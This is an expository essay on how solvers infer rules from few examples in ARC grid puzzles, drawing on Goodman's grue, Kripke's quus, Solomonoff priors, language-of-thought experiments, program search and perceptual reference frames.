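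People had long known that a past pattern can continue in many ways. Goodman asked which predicates, or words for properties, people may extend from observed cases to unobserved ones. He called these predicates projectible. "Green" is projectible and "grue" is not, even though arguments using either word have the same form. Goodman proposed that the projectible predicates are the entrenched ones, which people have often projected before. In the red-square puzzle, this would rule out a grue-like rule such as "move three cells if the bar is in cell 5 or 6, and otherwise stay put". It wouldn't decide between the two serious candidates, because people have always talked about both distance and touching.

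Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, replies that the symmetry between the two vocabularies is perfect only in contrived cases. Ordinarily, other facts distinguish green from grue. For example, emeralds owe their colour to traces of metals such as chromium, and nothing known about chromium depends on when someone first looks at the stone. This reply seems good for emeralds, but it helps much less with a new puzzle, where the solver has two or three pairs of grids and no such facts to draw on.

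### Kripke's "quus"

Goodman took it for granted that "green" means green, and asked what the evidence supports. In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, the American philosopher Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that a person is following one rule and not another. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives Kripke's definition of a second operation, *quus*, written ⊕:

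*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57,

*x* ⊕ *y* = 5 otherwise.

The person now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that the person has always meant quus by "plus", so the answer that agrees with past use is 5. Every sum the person has done fits both operations. Kripke wrote, "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples" (quoted in Sider, *Kripke on Wittgenstein*).

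The sceptic admits that the suggestion is wild. But if it is false, some fact about the person must make it false, and the sceptic asks what that fact is. The sceptic allows the person a perfect memory and full access to their own mind, so the difficulty is not a lack of knowledge. Kripke requires the fact to single out addition and to show why 125 is the answer the person *ought* to give.

One candidate is an instruction the person learned as a child: count out *x* marbles, count out *y* marbles, push the heaps together and count them all. The sceptic replies that by "count" the person may have meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the result is always 5 for a heap made from two heaps, one of them with 57 or more marbles. Any further instruction that explains "count" can be reinterpreted in the same way.

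Another candidate is the person's disposition to give the sum whenever anyone asks for it. But people die, and some numbers are too long for anyone to add, so a person's dispositions are finite too. They fit both addition and an operation that matches addition for every pair of numbers the person could manage and gives 5 for the rest. Dispositions also include bad habits. If someone reliably answers 10 to 6 + 5, we would naturally say that they mean addition and get it wrong, but if their disposition determines what they mean, they must mean something else. Philosophers who favour this approach have since refined it, and others hold that meaning addition is a basic fact that needs no further explanation.

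Kripke also rejected simplicity as a reason to dismiss quus. The lecture handout *The paradox and the solution* (2020) explains why with his example of electrons. Physicists cannot observe electrons directly, so they use simplicity to choose between hypotheses about them, but a being that could observe them directly would not need to. Simplicity may likewise help an outsider guess which operation someone means, but only if there is already a fact about which one they mean.

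Kripke's solution, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, was to stop looking in the individual for a fact that determines what they mean. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that people may say someone means addition when that person's answers agree with theirs in enough cases.

In a grid puzzle, the solver faces Goodman's problem of deciding which concepts to extend to the new input. Kripke's problem concerns what the maker meant. Suppose the maker intends "move right until touching the bar". The problem is to say what makes it false that they intended "move right until touching the bar if the gap is under 30 cells, and otherwise go to cell 5". No grid in ARC is more than 30 cells wide, so everything the maker has drawn fits both rules. This does no harm in practice, because the two rules give the same output for every grid the solver could meet, and the solver's mark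 depends only on the output.

### Bayes' rule and short descriptions

If many rules fit, a solver needs some reason to prefer one of them before seeing more examples. Probability theory has a standard way to include such a reason. Let *h* be a hypothesis and *E* the evidence. Bayes' rule is

P(*h* | *E*) = P(*E* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*E*).

Here P(*h*) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(*E* | *h*) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(*h* | *E*) is the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the evidence. P(*E*) is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels out when the solver compares two of them.

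Given the inputs, a rule for grids has a likelihood of 1 if it produces all the example outputs and 0 if it fails on at least one. The examples therefore eliminate the rules that fail but leave the odds between the remaining rules unchanged.

Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, proposed in 1964 that the prior should fall with description length, the number of bits needed to write the hypothesis in a given language:

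P(*h*) ∝ 2^(−length of *h*).

One way to explain this is to suppose that someone writes rules by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of producing one particular 8-bit rule is 1 in 2⁸, and each extra bit halves it. No complete rule in the language may be the beginning of another, because the probabilities could then add up to more than 1. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes Solomonoff's method of prediction as Bayes' rule with this kind of prior and a likelihood of 0 or 1.

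Suppose that "move three cells right" takes 8 bits and "move right until touching the bar" takes 10. These lengths are invented, but the calculation works the same way with real ones. Both rules fit both pairs, so the odds are

2^(−8) / 2^(−10) = 2² = 4.

The shorter rule is four times as probable. If these were the only two rules, its probability would be 80%, and a solver with a single attempt should put red in cell 4.

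Other rules can change this probability even if each one is improbable. Suppose that "go to the cell just left of the bar" takes 11 bits. It fits both pairs and, like the touching rule, gives cell 7 for the new input. The weights of the three rules are now in the ratio 8 to 2 to 1, so the probability of cell 7 rises from 20% to 3/11, or 27%. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that Solomonoff's method favours outcomes that short programs produce, and also outcomes that *many* programs produce.

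A single new example can overturn any of these odds. If a third pair shows red going from cell 3 to cell 9 with the bar in cell 10, then "move three cells right" has a likelihood of 0, and its shorter description no longer matters.

### Simplicity depends on the language

The lengths above assume a language in which a solver has to define touching, perhaps as "the next cell is not empty". In a language where "touching" is a primitive, a basic operation with its own short name, the second rule shrinks to 6 bits.

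| | Answer for the new input | Length without "touching" | Length with "touching" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Move three cells right" | cell 4 | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| "Move right until touching the bar" | cell 7 | 10 bits | 6 bits |
| Odds | | 4 to 1 for cell 4 | 4 to 1 for cell 7 |

The puzzle and the evidence haven't changed, but the solver should now put red in cell 7.

Goodman's point about "green" and "grue" also applies to programs. Neth's example is a string of ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, which has different primitives, the program that switches to ones is shorter, so a reasoner who uses that machine expects a one next.

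Defenders of Solomonoff's method answer with the invariance theorem. Let K_A(*x*) be the Kolmogorov complexity of *x* in language A, which is the length of the shortest program in A that outputs *x*. For any two languages A and B that can express every possible program, there is a constant *c* such that

|K_A(*x*) − K_B(*x*)| ≤ *c* for every *x*.

The reason is that a programmer can write a translator from B into A once and put it in front of any program in B, which gives a program in A that is longer only by the length of the translator. The same holds in the other direction, so *c* depends on the two languages but not on *x*. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) concludes that, after a finite number of steps, the evidence overrides any difference that the choice of language makes to the prior.

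The translator's length matters in a puzzle because the rules are short. A 100-bit translator adds a negligible amount to the description of a million-bit file, but the rules in the table are only 6 to 10 bits long. A change of 4 bits, well within what the theorem permits, was enough to reverse the odds. With a constant of 100 bits, one language may make a rule up to 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as another language does, relative to a fixed scale. Three examples cannot make up for that difference. In a row of ten cells, learning where red ended picks out one cell from ten, which gives about 3.3 bits, so three examples give about 10 bits in total.

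Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that, for any two fixed languages, a sequence's complexity *per symbol* becomes the same in both as the sequence grows longer. But when the sequence is fixed first, as it is for a puzzle solver, the languages can be chosen so that the two complexities differ by any amount.

No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior, because no program can find the shortest description of every string, so anyone who wants to use it needs an approximation. Neth shows that two computable approximations may disagree forever, so there is no guarantee that the choice of language stops mattering in the long run. Sterkenburg also questions how much simplicity contributes to the method's success. Solomonoff's method predicts well in the long run for any source of data that a program could simulate, but the proof requires only that the prior give every such source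 *some* weight, not that it give more weight to sources with shorter descriptions.

Description length can still help with puzzles, but a preference for short rules is only as good as the primitives used to write them. In 2026, Nicky Case and Nora Danger built AlexNot, an ARC solver that looks for the programs that best compress the examples and keeps a distribution over possible answers. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, they explain that they guide its search with pattern-matchers based on core knowledge, the basic assumptions about things such as objects and number that people share from early in life. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle.

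### Examples that someone has chosen

The maker of a puzzle chooses the example inputs, and that choice is evidence about the rule. The calculation so far leaves this evidence out because it treats the inputs as given.

Suppose a teacher thinks of a set of whole numbers from 1 to 100 and gives 8, 22 and 46 as examples. The set may be the 50 even numbers or all 100 numbers. If the teacher picks each example at random from the set, the probability of these three is (1/50)³ for the even numbers and (1/100)³ for all the numbers, so the examples favour the even numbers by 8 to 1. Psychologists call this preference for the smaller set the size principle. If a learner instead picks the three numbers and the teacher only confirms that they belong, both hypotheses predict the confirmations with certainty, so the odds do not change.

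In the red-square puzzle, the bar is a clue of this sort. A maker whose rule is "move three cells right" does not need a bar. Suppose one such maker in ten draws a bar anyway, to mislead the solver, while every maker whose rule involves touching has to draw one. Without "touching" as a primitive, the odds were 4 to 1 for moving three cells. The bar multiplies them by 1/10, to 2 to 5, so the touching rule now has a probability of 5/7, or 71%. If a computer had scattered bars over every row regardless of the rule, the odds would still be 4 to 1.

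The gaps are less informative. Both are three cells, and a maker who wanted to teach either rule would have included a row with a different gap. This suggests that the maker either never noticed the other rule or meant the examples to mislead.

A good teacher picks the examples most likely to lead a learner to the right rule, rather than drawing them at random. A learner who knows this can draw conclusions from what the teacher left out. If red stayed put whenever the bar was beyond cell 6, a helpful maker would have shown such a row. Its absence gives the solver a reason other than description length to ignore grue-like rules, as long as the maker is helpful.

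To get their figure of 80%, He and colleagues drew between one and four examples at random from each problem's full collection, which broke up the set that the maker had put together. A person with the complete puzzle probably faces fewer good rival rules than that figure suggests.

### An instinct for guessing

No teacher chooses the examples that scientists observe, so scientists need other help in finding good hypotheses. Peirce thought this help came from an evolved instinct he called insight, which he connected with simplicity in 1908. He had once thought that scientists should prefer the *logically* simplest hypothesis, the one that adds least to what they have observed. He later decided that the simplest hypothesis, in the sense that matters, is the one that comes most easily and naturally to the mind. In effect, this uses the human mind as the language for measuring a hypothesis's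 description length.

The American linguist Noam Chomsky took up the idea in the 1960s. A child hears a finite number of sentences, which fit an unlimited number of grammars, yet children who grow up in the same community arrive at much the same one. Chomsky argued that an inborn faculty for language limits the grammars people can consider, so the child never considers most of the possibilities. He compared this with Peirce's view that there must be inborn limits on the hypotheses people consider. Grammar is a favourable case for the theory because the speakers whose rules the child has to infer were born with the same limits.

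Physics is a harder case because natural selection favours beliefs that keep people alive, and these need not be true. "Heavy things fall faster than light ones" works well enough for stones and leaves, but it is false in a vacuum. Selection also cannot explain why people project "green" rather than "grue". If *t* is still in the future, ancestors who expected grue emeralds would have behaved exactly like ancestors who expected green ones and left just as many children.

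Chomsky came to reject Peirce's appeal to evolution. In 1988 he argued that the ability to solve scientific problems could hardly have helped anyone's ancestors survive. People have a capacity to form certain kinds of theory, and in his view it is luck if some of those theories are true. Peirce's observation that physicists need surprisingly few guesses could still be right, whatever the explanation. But it is based on problems that physicists have solved, where a human guess turned out to be good enough.

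## Rules composed from simpler operations

Inborn limits might explain why people ignore most of the rules that fit their examples, but not how they think of rules they have never encountered. One theory is that people build new rules from a small set of simpler operations, much as a programmer builds a program. The red-square puzzle shows how this could work. In the small programming language below, an arrow means "may become".

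- RULE → `right`, `left`, `repeat(NUMBER, RULE)`, `until(TEST, RULE)` or `then(RULE, RULE)`
- TEST → `touching(OBJECT)` or `not(TEST)`
- OBJECT → `bar` or `edge`
- NUMBER → any whole number from 1 to 9

The numbers and the words in lower case are the primitives, and the four lines are a grammar, which determines how primitives combine. A programmer starts with RULE and replaces the words in capitals until none are left. For example, RULE becomes `until(TEST, RULE)`, then `until(touching(OBJECT), RULE)`, then `until(touching(bar), RULE)` and finally `until(touching(bar), right)`. This program moves red right one cell at a time until it touches the bar.

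| Program | Pair 1 (red ends at 4) | Pair 2 (red ends at 5) | New input |
|---|---|---|---|
| `repeat(3, right)` | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| `until(touching(bar), right)` | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| `then(until(touching(bar), right), left)` | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The third program moves red up to the bar and then back one cell, so it fails on both pairs. The grammar still produces it, along with infinitely many other programs, because a RULE can contain another RULE.

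In 1975 the American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people think in a mental language with this kind of structure, which he called the language of thought. The concept "lift", for instance, might combine the simpler concepts "cause", "go" and "up". The *probabilistic* language of thought adds that people weigh the hypotheses they build by something like Bayes' rule, balancing a rule's length against its fit to the examples. Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg, in *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, call human knowledge "productive", because people recombine concepts to describe new situations, and "graded", because they hold beliefs to different degrees. (This is the psychologist Noah Goodman, not the Nelson Goodman who invented "grue".)

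If the theory is right, a rule should be harder to learn when it takes more primitives to write, other things being equal. Psychologists can test this prediction. The theory doesn't require anyone to think in computer code, and its supporters grant that much human thinking works in other ways, such as by picturing what will happen.

### Which primitives people use

Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, turned the theory into a model called Rational Rules. Its grammar builds rules through a series of replacements, joining features with "and" and "or". A rule's prior probability is the product of the probabilities of the replacements that produce it, so longer rules are less probable. The model averages over all possible values of the replacement probabilities instead of fixing them in advance, which gives higher priors to rules that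 reuse a feature. For example, the rule "features 1 and 3 are both 0, or features 2 and 4 are both 0" has a prior of 5.9 × 10⁻⁸. Replacing feature 2 with a second use of feature 1 nearly triples this to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. The model also allows a small chance that any example is an exception to the rule, so a short rule with an exception can be more probable than a long rule that fits every example.

To test the model, Goodman and colleagues showed 47 students drawings of imaginary amoebas. The amoebas varied in seven two-valued features, such as body shape or the presence of fins, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible amoebas. In each run, a student studied three to six members of a species and two non-members for 15 to 30 seconds, then classified all 128 without feedback. The model predicted the pattern of answers better than chance in 85% of the 140 runs, using the same settings for every student. Most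 students seem to have used rules about only one or two features.

One student saw five amoebas. A rule about the first feature fitted all five, but 97% of the student's 128 answers matched a rule about the fifth feature that fitted only four. The student may never have thought of the better rule, or may have forgotten the amoeba that didn't fit, since the examples were no longer on the screen.

Goodman and colleagues chose the primitives themselves, so their results support the idea that people use short rules more than they support "and" and "or" in particular. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, set out to discover the primitives by experiment. Their method relies on the fact that two languages can express exactly the same rules at different lengths. "Not both", for example, is a single primitive from which a programmer can build every rule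 that "and", "or" and "not" can build, but "red or square" becomes

not-both(not-both(red, red), not-both(square, square)).

People who thought in this language should find "red or square" surprisingly hard. Similarly, anyone who has the exclusive "or" as a primitive should find "red or square, but not both" no harder than "red or square". A rule's simplicity depends on the language, which was a difficulty for Nelson Goodman's readers, but it means psychologists can find out which language people use by comparing how hard they find different rules.

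The experiment had 1,596 participants and 108 rules. Each participant had to work out what "wudsy" meant in an alien language. For each of up to 25 sets of one to five coloured shapes, they marked the shapes they thought were wudsy and then saw the correct answers. Earlier sets stayed on the screen. Some rules concerned an object by itself, such as "circle and blue", and others compared it with the rest of the set, such as "the same shape as a blue object". Piantadosi and colleagues fitted the model to some sequences of examples, then measured how well different languages predicted participants' answers to other sequences. The scores below are for the simpler rules, and a score closer to zero is better.

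| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| "And", "or", "not", "implies", "if and only if" | −16,297 |
| "And", "or", "not" | −16,427 |
| "Not both" alone | −16,816 |
| The first language, with no preference for short rules | −19,122 |
| Similarity to remembered examples, with no rules | −23,634 |
| Single features, with no way to combine them | −31,671 |

The large differences at the bottom of the table are good evidence that people combine features into rules and prefer short ones. The evidence about particular primitives is weaker. The richest language did significantly better than the one built from "not both", but its advantage over the one built from "and", "or" and "not" was not statistically significant. For the full set of 108 rules, the best language also had "there is", "for all" and an operation for "at most one". Adding a way to generalise over properties, as in "there is a colour that all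 of them share", made the predictions worse.

Piantadosi and colleagues could compare only languages that someone had thought of, so even the best of them may be a poor account of how people think. They also point out that people can understand "not both" and might use it in other tasks. Still, the preference for combining simple parts doesn't seem to be limited to logical rules. In *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions* (Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2016), people who were asked how a curve would continue preferred continuations composed of simpler patterns.

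### Finding one program among millions

Even when a language can express a rule, there may be too many possible programs to search for it. Suppose a program is a chain of steps and each step can be any of 20 operations. There are 20⁵ = 3.2 million five-step programs and 20⁸ = 25.6 billion eight-step ones. A computer that tests a million programs a second would take about three seconds to test all the five-step programs, seven hours for the eight-step ones and four months for the ten-step ones. A person who could test two a second would need 18 days for the five-step programs alone. Real languages forbid some combinations, such as taking the second element of the number 3, but the number of programs still grows exponentially with their length.

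People therefore can't be going through the whole list. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, proposed that the mind takes a kind of random walk. It holds one hypothesis, *h*, thinks of a similar one, *h*′, and adopts it with probability

min[1, P(*E* | *h*′)P(*h*′) / P(*E* | *h*)P(*h*)].

A more probable hypothesis always replaces the current one, and a less probable one sometimes does. In the earlier calculation, "move three cells right" was four times as probable as "move right until touching the bar". A solver who held the touching rule would therefore always switch to the three-cell rule when it came to mind, while a solver who held the three-cell rule would switch to the touching rule one time in four. If these were the only two rules, a long walk would spend 80% of its time on the three-cell rule, which matches that rule's probability. The result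 of a short walk depends much more on where it started.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested this last prediction by telling 59 people about one object in a scene, such as a table, and asking how likely the scene was to also contain an object starting with a certain letter. One version of the question gave typical examples ("a chair, a computer, a curtain or any other object starting with C"), another gave odd ones ("a cannon, a cow, a canoe..."), and a third gave none. The correct answer is the same for all three, but typical examples raised people's estimates and odd examples lowered them. In the model, a walk that starts at an improbable object such as a cannon soon moves away from it, often to objects that start with other letters.

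A second experiment, with 180 people, found the effect of odd examples but not of typical ones. The model also predicted that both effects would grow if people had less time or attention. Dasgupta and colleagues gave 62 people five seconds instead of 20, and made 69 others remember three digits while they answered. Each of these experiments gave clear support for only one of the two effects. People didn't have to invent a rule in any of the four experiments, so the results are at best indirect evidence about puzzles. If people search for rules in this way, someone who starts with `repeat(3, right)` can reach `repeat(4, right)` by changing one number, but has to replace most of the program to reach the touching rule.

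Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, studied rules directly. Their participants saw a list of numbers, typed the list they thought a hidden rule would turn it into, and then saw the correct answer. There were 11 lists for each rule. One rule repeats every number, turning [1, 3, 9, 7] into [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7], and almost everyone learned it within three examples. About half the participants never learned the rule behind this pair:

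[7, 9, 0, 2, 6, 8, 3, 4, 6] → [0, 9, 7, 4, 6, 3]

[1, 7, 8, 2, 5, 6, 1] → [8, 7, 1, 4, 5, 1]

Under one rule, the output is the third, second and first numbers of the input, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers. Across 100 rules and 389 people, accuracy averaged 52% and ranged from 4% to 87% for individual rules. Most participants who described their background had never programmed, and they did nearly as well as those with substantial experience (49% versus 53%).

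Rule and colleagues suspected that people don't assemble such rules one primitive at a time. Their model, MPL, also has operations called metaprimitives, which revise programs. One stores the examples as a program that works only for those examples. Another, anti-unification, compares stored examples to find what they share. In the two examples above, the outputs begin with 0 and 8, which are also the third numbers of the inputs, so the rule must copy the input's third number to the start of the output. Both outputs have a 4 in fourth place, so the 4 is fixed. MPL derives much of the rule from the examples this way, while an ordinary search would have to find it by chance.

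Fleet is a model that searches the same programs as MPL but without metaprimitives. With 500,000 search steps for each list, both models matched human performance. With 5,000 steps, Fleet did much worse, while MPL still learned at least 84% as many rules as it had with 500,000. Even 5,000 steps may be more than people take. Participants took a median of 14.7 seconds to answer, and if a mental step takes between half a second and a second, a fairly slow answer of 30 seconds leaves time for only 30 to 60 steps. MPL stayed within the range of human performance with as few as 20 steps.

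This result is striking, but Rule and colleagues mostly chose problems that suited their metaprimitives. MPL gave no correct answers for 12 of the rules, all of which require a procedure that calls itself. They include reversing a list and finding its largest number, which most people found easy. Anti-unification also needs examples that someone has already described in a helpful way. In the red-square puzzle, the cells where red ends match neither its starting cells nor the bars. The pattern appears only if the solver writes the endings as "start + 3" or "bar − 1", and the choice between them determines which rule the solver finds.

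### Making new primitives

People can also shorten a search by turning a combination they have used before into a single operation. In a language without `touching`, the test for contact with the bar takes three steps: find the next cell, check whether it is empty, and reverse the answer. Someone who has needed this test in several puzzles could store it under one name. This adds a 21st operation to the language, but a five-step rule that includes the test shrinks to three steps. There are 21³ = 9,261 three-step programs, about 350 times fewer than the original 3.2 million five-step programs. An eight-step rule that uses the test twice shrinks to four steps, with 194,481 candidates instead of 25.6 billion.

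Each new operation also enlarges the search. A five-step rule that doesn't involve contact is now one of 21⁵, or about 4.1 million, candidates, so it makes sense to store only combinations that come up often.

The best-known algorithm for choosing these simpler operations is DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2021. It alternates between wake and sleep phases. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve a collection of problems, guided by a neural network in choosing which operations to try. In one sleep phase, it looks for fragments that recur in its solutions and adds a fragment to its library if this reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. In the other, it trains the network on problems it has solved and on new ones it makes by running random programs. Starting from basic list operations, DreamCoder built an operation that selects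 certain elements, used that to find the largest element, and eventually used its new operations to sort a list.

Later systems replaced parts of this design. In 2023 Matthew Bowers and colleagues published Stitch, which finds recurring fragments far faster. That year Gabriel Grand and colleagues combined Stitch with a language model in LILO. The model writes candidate programs, Stitch extracts recurring fragments as new operations, and the model gives each operation an English name and description to help it use the operation appropriately later.

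There is some evidence that people build up concepts in a similar way. Goodman and colleagues had suggested that a concept, once learned, could serve as a feature in later ones. Bonan Zhao, Christopher Lucas and Neil Bramley tested a model of this in four experiments with 570 participants, reported in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2024). In their task, the stripes and spots on one object changed the length of another. People who first saw examples of a simple part of the rule, and then examples of the whole, were more likely to find the whole rule than people who saw the same examples in the opposite order. An ideal Bayesian reasoner with a fixed language would draw the same conclusion from both orders. The difference makes sense if people store the simple part and reuse it when they reach the harder examples.

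### Does ARC have a fixed set of rules?

Johnson and colleagues argue that ARC puzzles call for abduction rather than induction because the puzzles were not generated from a grammar. In many experiments on the language of thought, they observe, researchers first choose the primitives and the grammar, then use them to generate the rules that participants must learn, so participants only meet rules that the grammar expresses easily. Chollet made ARC's puzzles by hand, so a solver has to come up with new rules or concepts on the spot and work out which features of the grids matter. Johnson and colleagues compare ARC in this respect to Bongard problems, in which the solver has to find what distinguishes one group of drawings from another and the rule could be almost anything.

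Their description of earlier research is only partly true of the experiments above. It fits Rule and colleagues best, since all 100 list rules had to be expressible in the models' small language. Goodman and colleagues picked their example amoebas at random, and Piantadosi and colleagues chose their rules by hand, although with certain logical operations in mind. But in both of these experiments, participants could easily see which features might matter, since the objects differed only in a few obvious ways.

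A more serious problem with the argument is that how someone made a puzzle doesn't determine what another person needs to solve it. A solver can't tell whether a grammar generated the red-square puzzle or a person drew it, and has to think of the bar in either case. Conversely, a hand-made puzzle may require nothing new from a solver who has seen many like it.

Defenders of the language of thought can also reply that a universal language, one that can express any procedure a computer can carry out, already contains every ARC rule. The language that Rule and colleagues used for lists is universal. On this view, a solver never adds a rule to the space of possibilities, and the only open question is how the solver searches it. This reply works for any language powerful enough to be a serious account of how people solve ARC puzzles, but not for some weaker languages. A language that can only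 combine an object's own features, as in "circle and blue", can't express "the tallest in the set", so adding "for all" extends what it can express.

The reply is correct about which rules a language can express, but less convincing about the solver's hypothesis space. Someone with time for 60 guesses cannot realistically consider most of the 25.6 billion eight-step programs, even though that person's mental language can express them all. Making `touching` a primitive doesn't let the language express any new rules, but it may help the solver find the right one. MPL and Fleet could express the same programs and differed only in how they searched, yet with 5,000 steps MPL matched people and Fleet fell well short. So Johnson and colleagues are right that the difficulty of ARC lies largely in coming up with the rule, but this is true whether or not a grammar existed beforehand.

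Fodor argued that people can't learn a truly new primitive, because learning a concept means testing hypotheses about it, and people can state those hypotheses only in concepts they already have. `Touching` is not a counterexample, since it abbreviates three older operations. Rule and colleagues say it remains unclear how to model people's apparent ability to create genuinely new symbols.

For most ARC puzzles, a solver may not need any. But the grid contains only coloured cells, and even the simple programs at the start of this section assume that the solver has already divided the row into a red square, a bar and empty space, and knows which way is right.

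## Objects and reference frames

Before proposing a rule, a solver has to decide which cells belong together and where to measure positions from. An object is a group of cells that the solver treats as one thing, and a part is a smaller group within an object. A reference frame is an origin and a set of axes for describing positions and directions. A person can fix it to the grid, to an object or to their own point of view.

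How the solver divides the grid into objects can change the answer even when the rule stays the same. Suppose a row has red cells at positions 1 and 3 and a bar at position 8, and the rule is that red moves right until it touches the bar. If the red cells are parts of one object, they keep their spacing and end at positions 5 and 7. If they are separate objects, one stops at the bar and the other behind it, so they end at positions 6 and 7.

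### One movement in two frames

The two rules for the original red-square puzzle describe the square's movement differently. The table gives the square's position first in the grid's frame, counting from the left edge, and then in the bar's frame, where the bar is at 0 and cells to its left are negative.

| | Bar | Red in the grid's frame | Red in the bar's frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 5 | 1 → 4 | −4 → −1 |
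| Pair 2 | 6 | 2 → 5 | −4 → −1 |
| New input, "move three cells right" | 8 | 1 → 4 | −7 → −4 |
| New input, "move right until touching the bar" | 8 | 1 → 7 | −7 → −1 |

In the grid's frame, the obvious pattern is that red's number rises by three. In the bar's frame the two pairs are identical, and it is easier to notice that red always ends at −1. "Move three cells right" is the same rule in both frames, because moving the origin changes the start and the end by the same amount:

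(end − bar) − (start − bar) = end − start.

The touching rule is simple only in the bar's frame. In the grid's frame, its answers are 4, 5 and 7, which a solver can't explain without referring to the bar's position.

The direction of the axes matters too. Suppose a third pair has the bar at 2, and red moves from 8 to 3. A solver who thinks in terms of left and right now needs one rule for bars to the right of red and another for bars to the left, while a solver whose axis points from red to the bar needs only "move towards the bar until touching it".

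### How the frame changes what people see

A square turned by 45 degrees has the same sides and angles, but people call it a diamond. Rock (1974), in *Orientation and Form*, credits this observation to the nineteenth-century physicist Ernst Mach. Even shapes people have never seen before look different when turned, so Rock argues that unfamiliarity with the turned view can't be the only reason. According to the summary in Scientific American, which first published the article as *The Perception of Disoriented Figures*, the likely reason is that people automatically give a shape a top, a bottom and sides.

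Turning a picture changes both the image on the retina and the picture's orientation in the room. Psychologists separated the two by tilting the viewer instead. People with tilted heads have little trouble recognising an upright figure, unless they are upside down or the figure is as complex as handwriting. Recognition therefore depends mostly on which side of the figure they take to be the top, which they usually judge by gravity and by the vertical and horizontal lines around them.

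Some shapes allow more than one reference frame. An equilateral triangle has three lines of symmetry, and there is evidence that people see it in terms of one of them at a time. In the early 1980s, Stephen Palmer and his colleagues studied how the arrangement and texture of such triangles affect the way people see them, in work that Kawazu (1988) reviewed in a Japanese technical report. Palmer later studied how symmetry influences the choice of frame.

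The choice of frame can also change which parts people see. Hinton (1979), in *Some Demonstrations of the Effects of Structural Descriptions in Mental Imagery*, asked more than twenty people, many of them vision researchers, to imagine a wire cube on a table, then to imagine turning it until it stood on one corner with the opposite corner directly above. They marked the top corner with a fingertip and pointed to where the other corners would be. Only one person got it right. Most thought there were four other corners, and often placed them in a flat square halfway up.

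There are six. If each corner has coordinates *x*, *y* and *z* that are either 0 or 1, with the bottom corner at (0, 0, 0) and the top one at (1, 1, 1), then a corner's height, as a fraction of the total, is

(*x* + *y* + *z*) / 3.

Three corners have a single 1 in their coordinates, so they are a third of the way up. Three others have two 1s and are two thirds of the way up. These six corners form a zigzag ring.

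Hinton's explanation is that people normally describe a cube by its square faces and upright edges, which is little help once the diagonal is vertical. Taking the diagonal as the top-to-bottom axis instead divides the cube into a tripod at the top, an upside-down tripod at the bottom and a zigzag ring between them. People did better on a tilt that kept the front and back faces aligned, since they could treat it as a two-dimensional problem. Anyone looking at a real wire cube could see at once that more than four corners remained. These demonstrations were informal but are easy to repeat.

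Hinton found evidence that people choose directions, but not that they choose an origin. If people chose an origin, he reasoned, moving it while keeping the directions the same should make an object look different, and he knew of no such effect. People might instead describe how pairs of parts relate to each other, which requires directions but no origin. For example, "Red ends immediately to the left of the bar" gives the same cell as −1 in the bar's frame. A solver can therefore find the touching rule without numbering cells.

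### Core knowledge

People don't approach a grid with every possible division in mind. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that humans have a few systems of core knowledge, which are either innate or develop early in life. *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, lists four:

- objects, including the knowledge that the world divides into things with physical properties
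- number, including small quantities and comparisons such as "more" and "largest"
- geometry, including lines, symmetry and containment
- agents, which have intentions and act to achieve goals

Chollet drew on Spelke's work when he designed ARC, so that solvers would need little other knowledge. Mitchell says Chollet assumed only the first three systems, but *ARCLE* (2024), which describes software for training AI systems on ARC, includes goals as well. It may help to think of the red square as trying to reach the bar, even though a coloured square has no goals.

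Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, sorted 75 ARC puzzles by the main kind of core knowledge each required. They assigned 31 to geometry and pattern, 20 to objects, 15 to number and 9 to goals. In their first experiment, they found no significant difference in difficulty between the four groups.

Core knowledge makes some ways of dividing tiles into objects more natural than others, but it doesn't always determine which one is right. In one of the 75 puzzles, the solver has to turn same-coloured tiles green if they form a connected group of fewer than three. Three tiles of one colour that meet only at their corners could count as one group of three, which keeps its colour, or as three groups of one, which all turn green.

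### How people solve the puzzles

Johnson and colleagues recruited 95 people online and gave each 10 puzzles from a set of 40. Average accuracy per puzzle was 83.8% within three attempts, and about 62% of the people who tried the hardest puzzle failed to solve it. Participants typically looked at a puzzle for about half a minute before they changed any cells. Puzzles that involved logic, rotations or flips tended to be the hardest, and simple colour changes were easier. The difficulty of rotations fits Rock's findings, although orientation can't explain why logic puzzles were hard.

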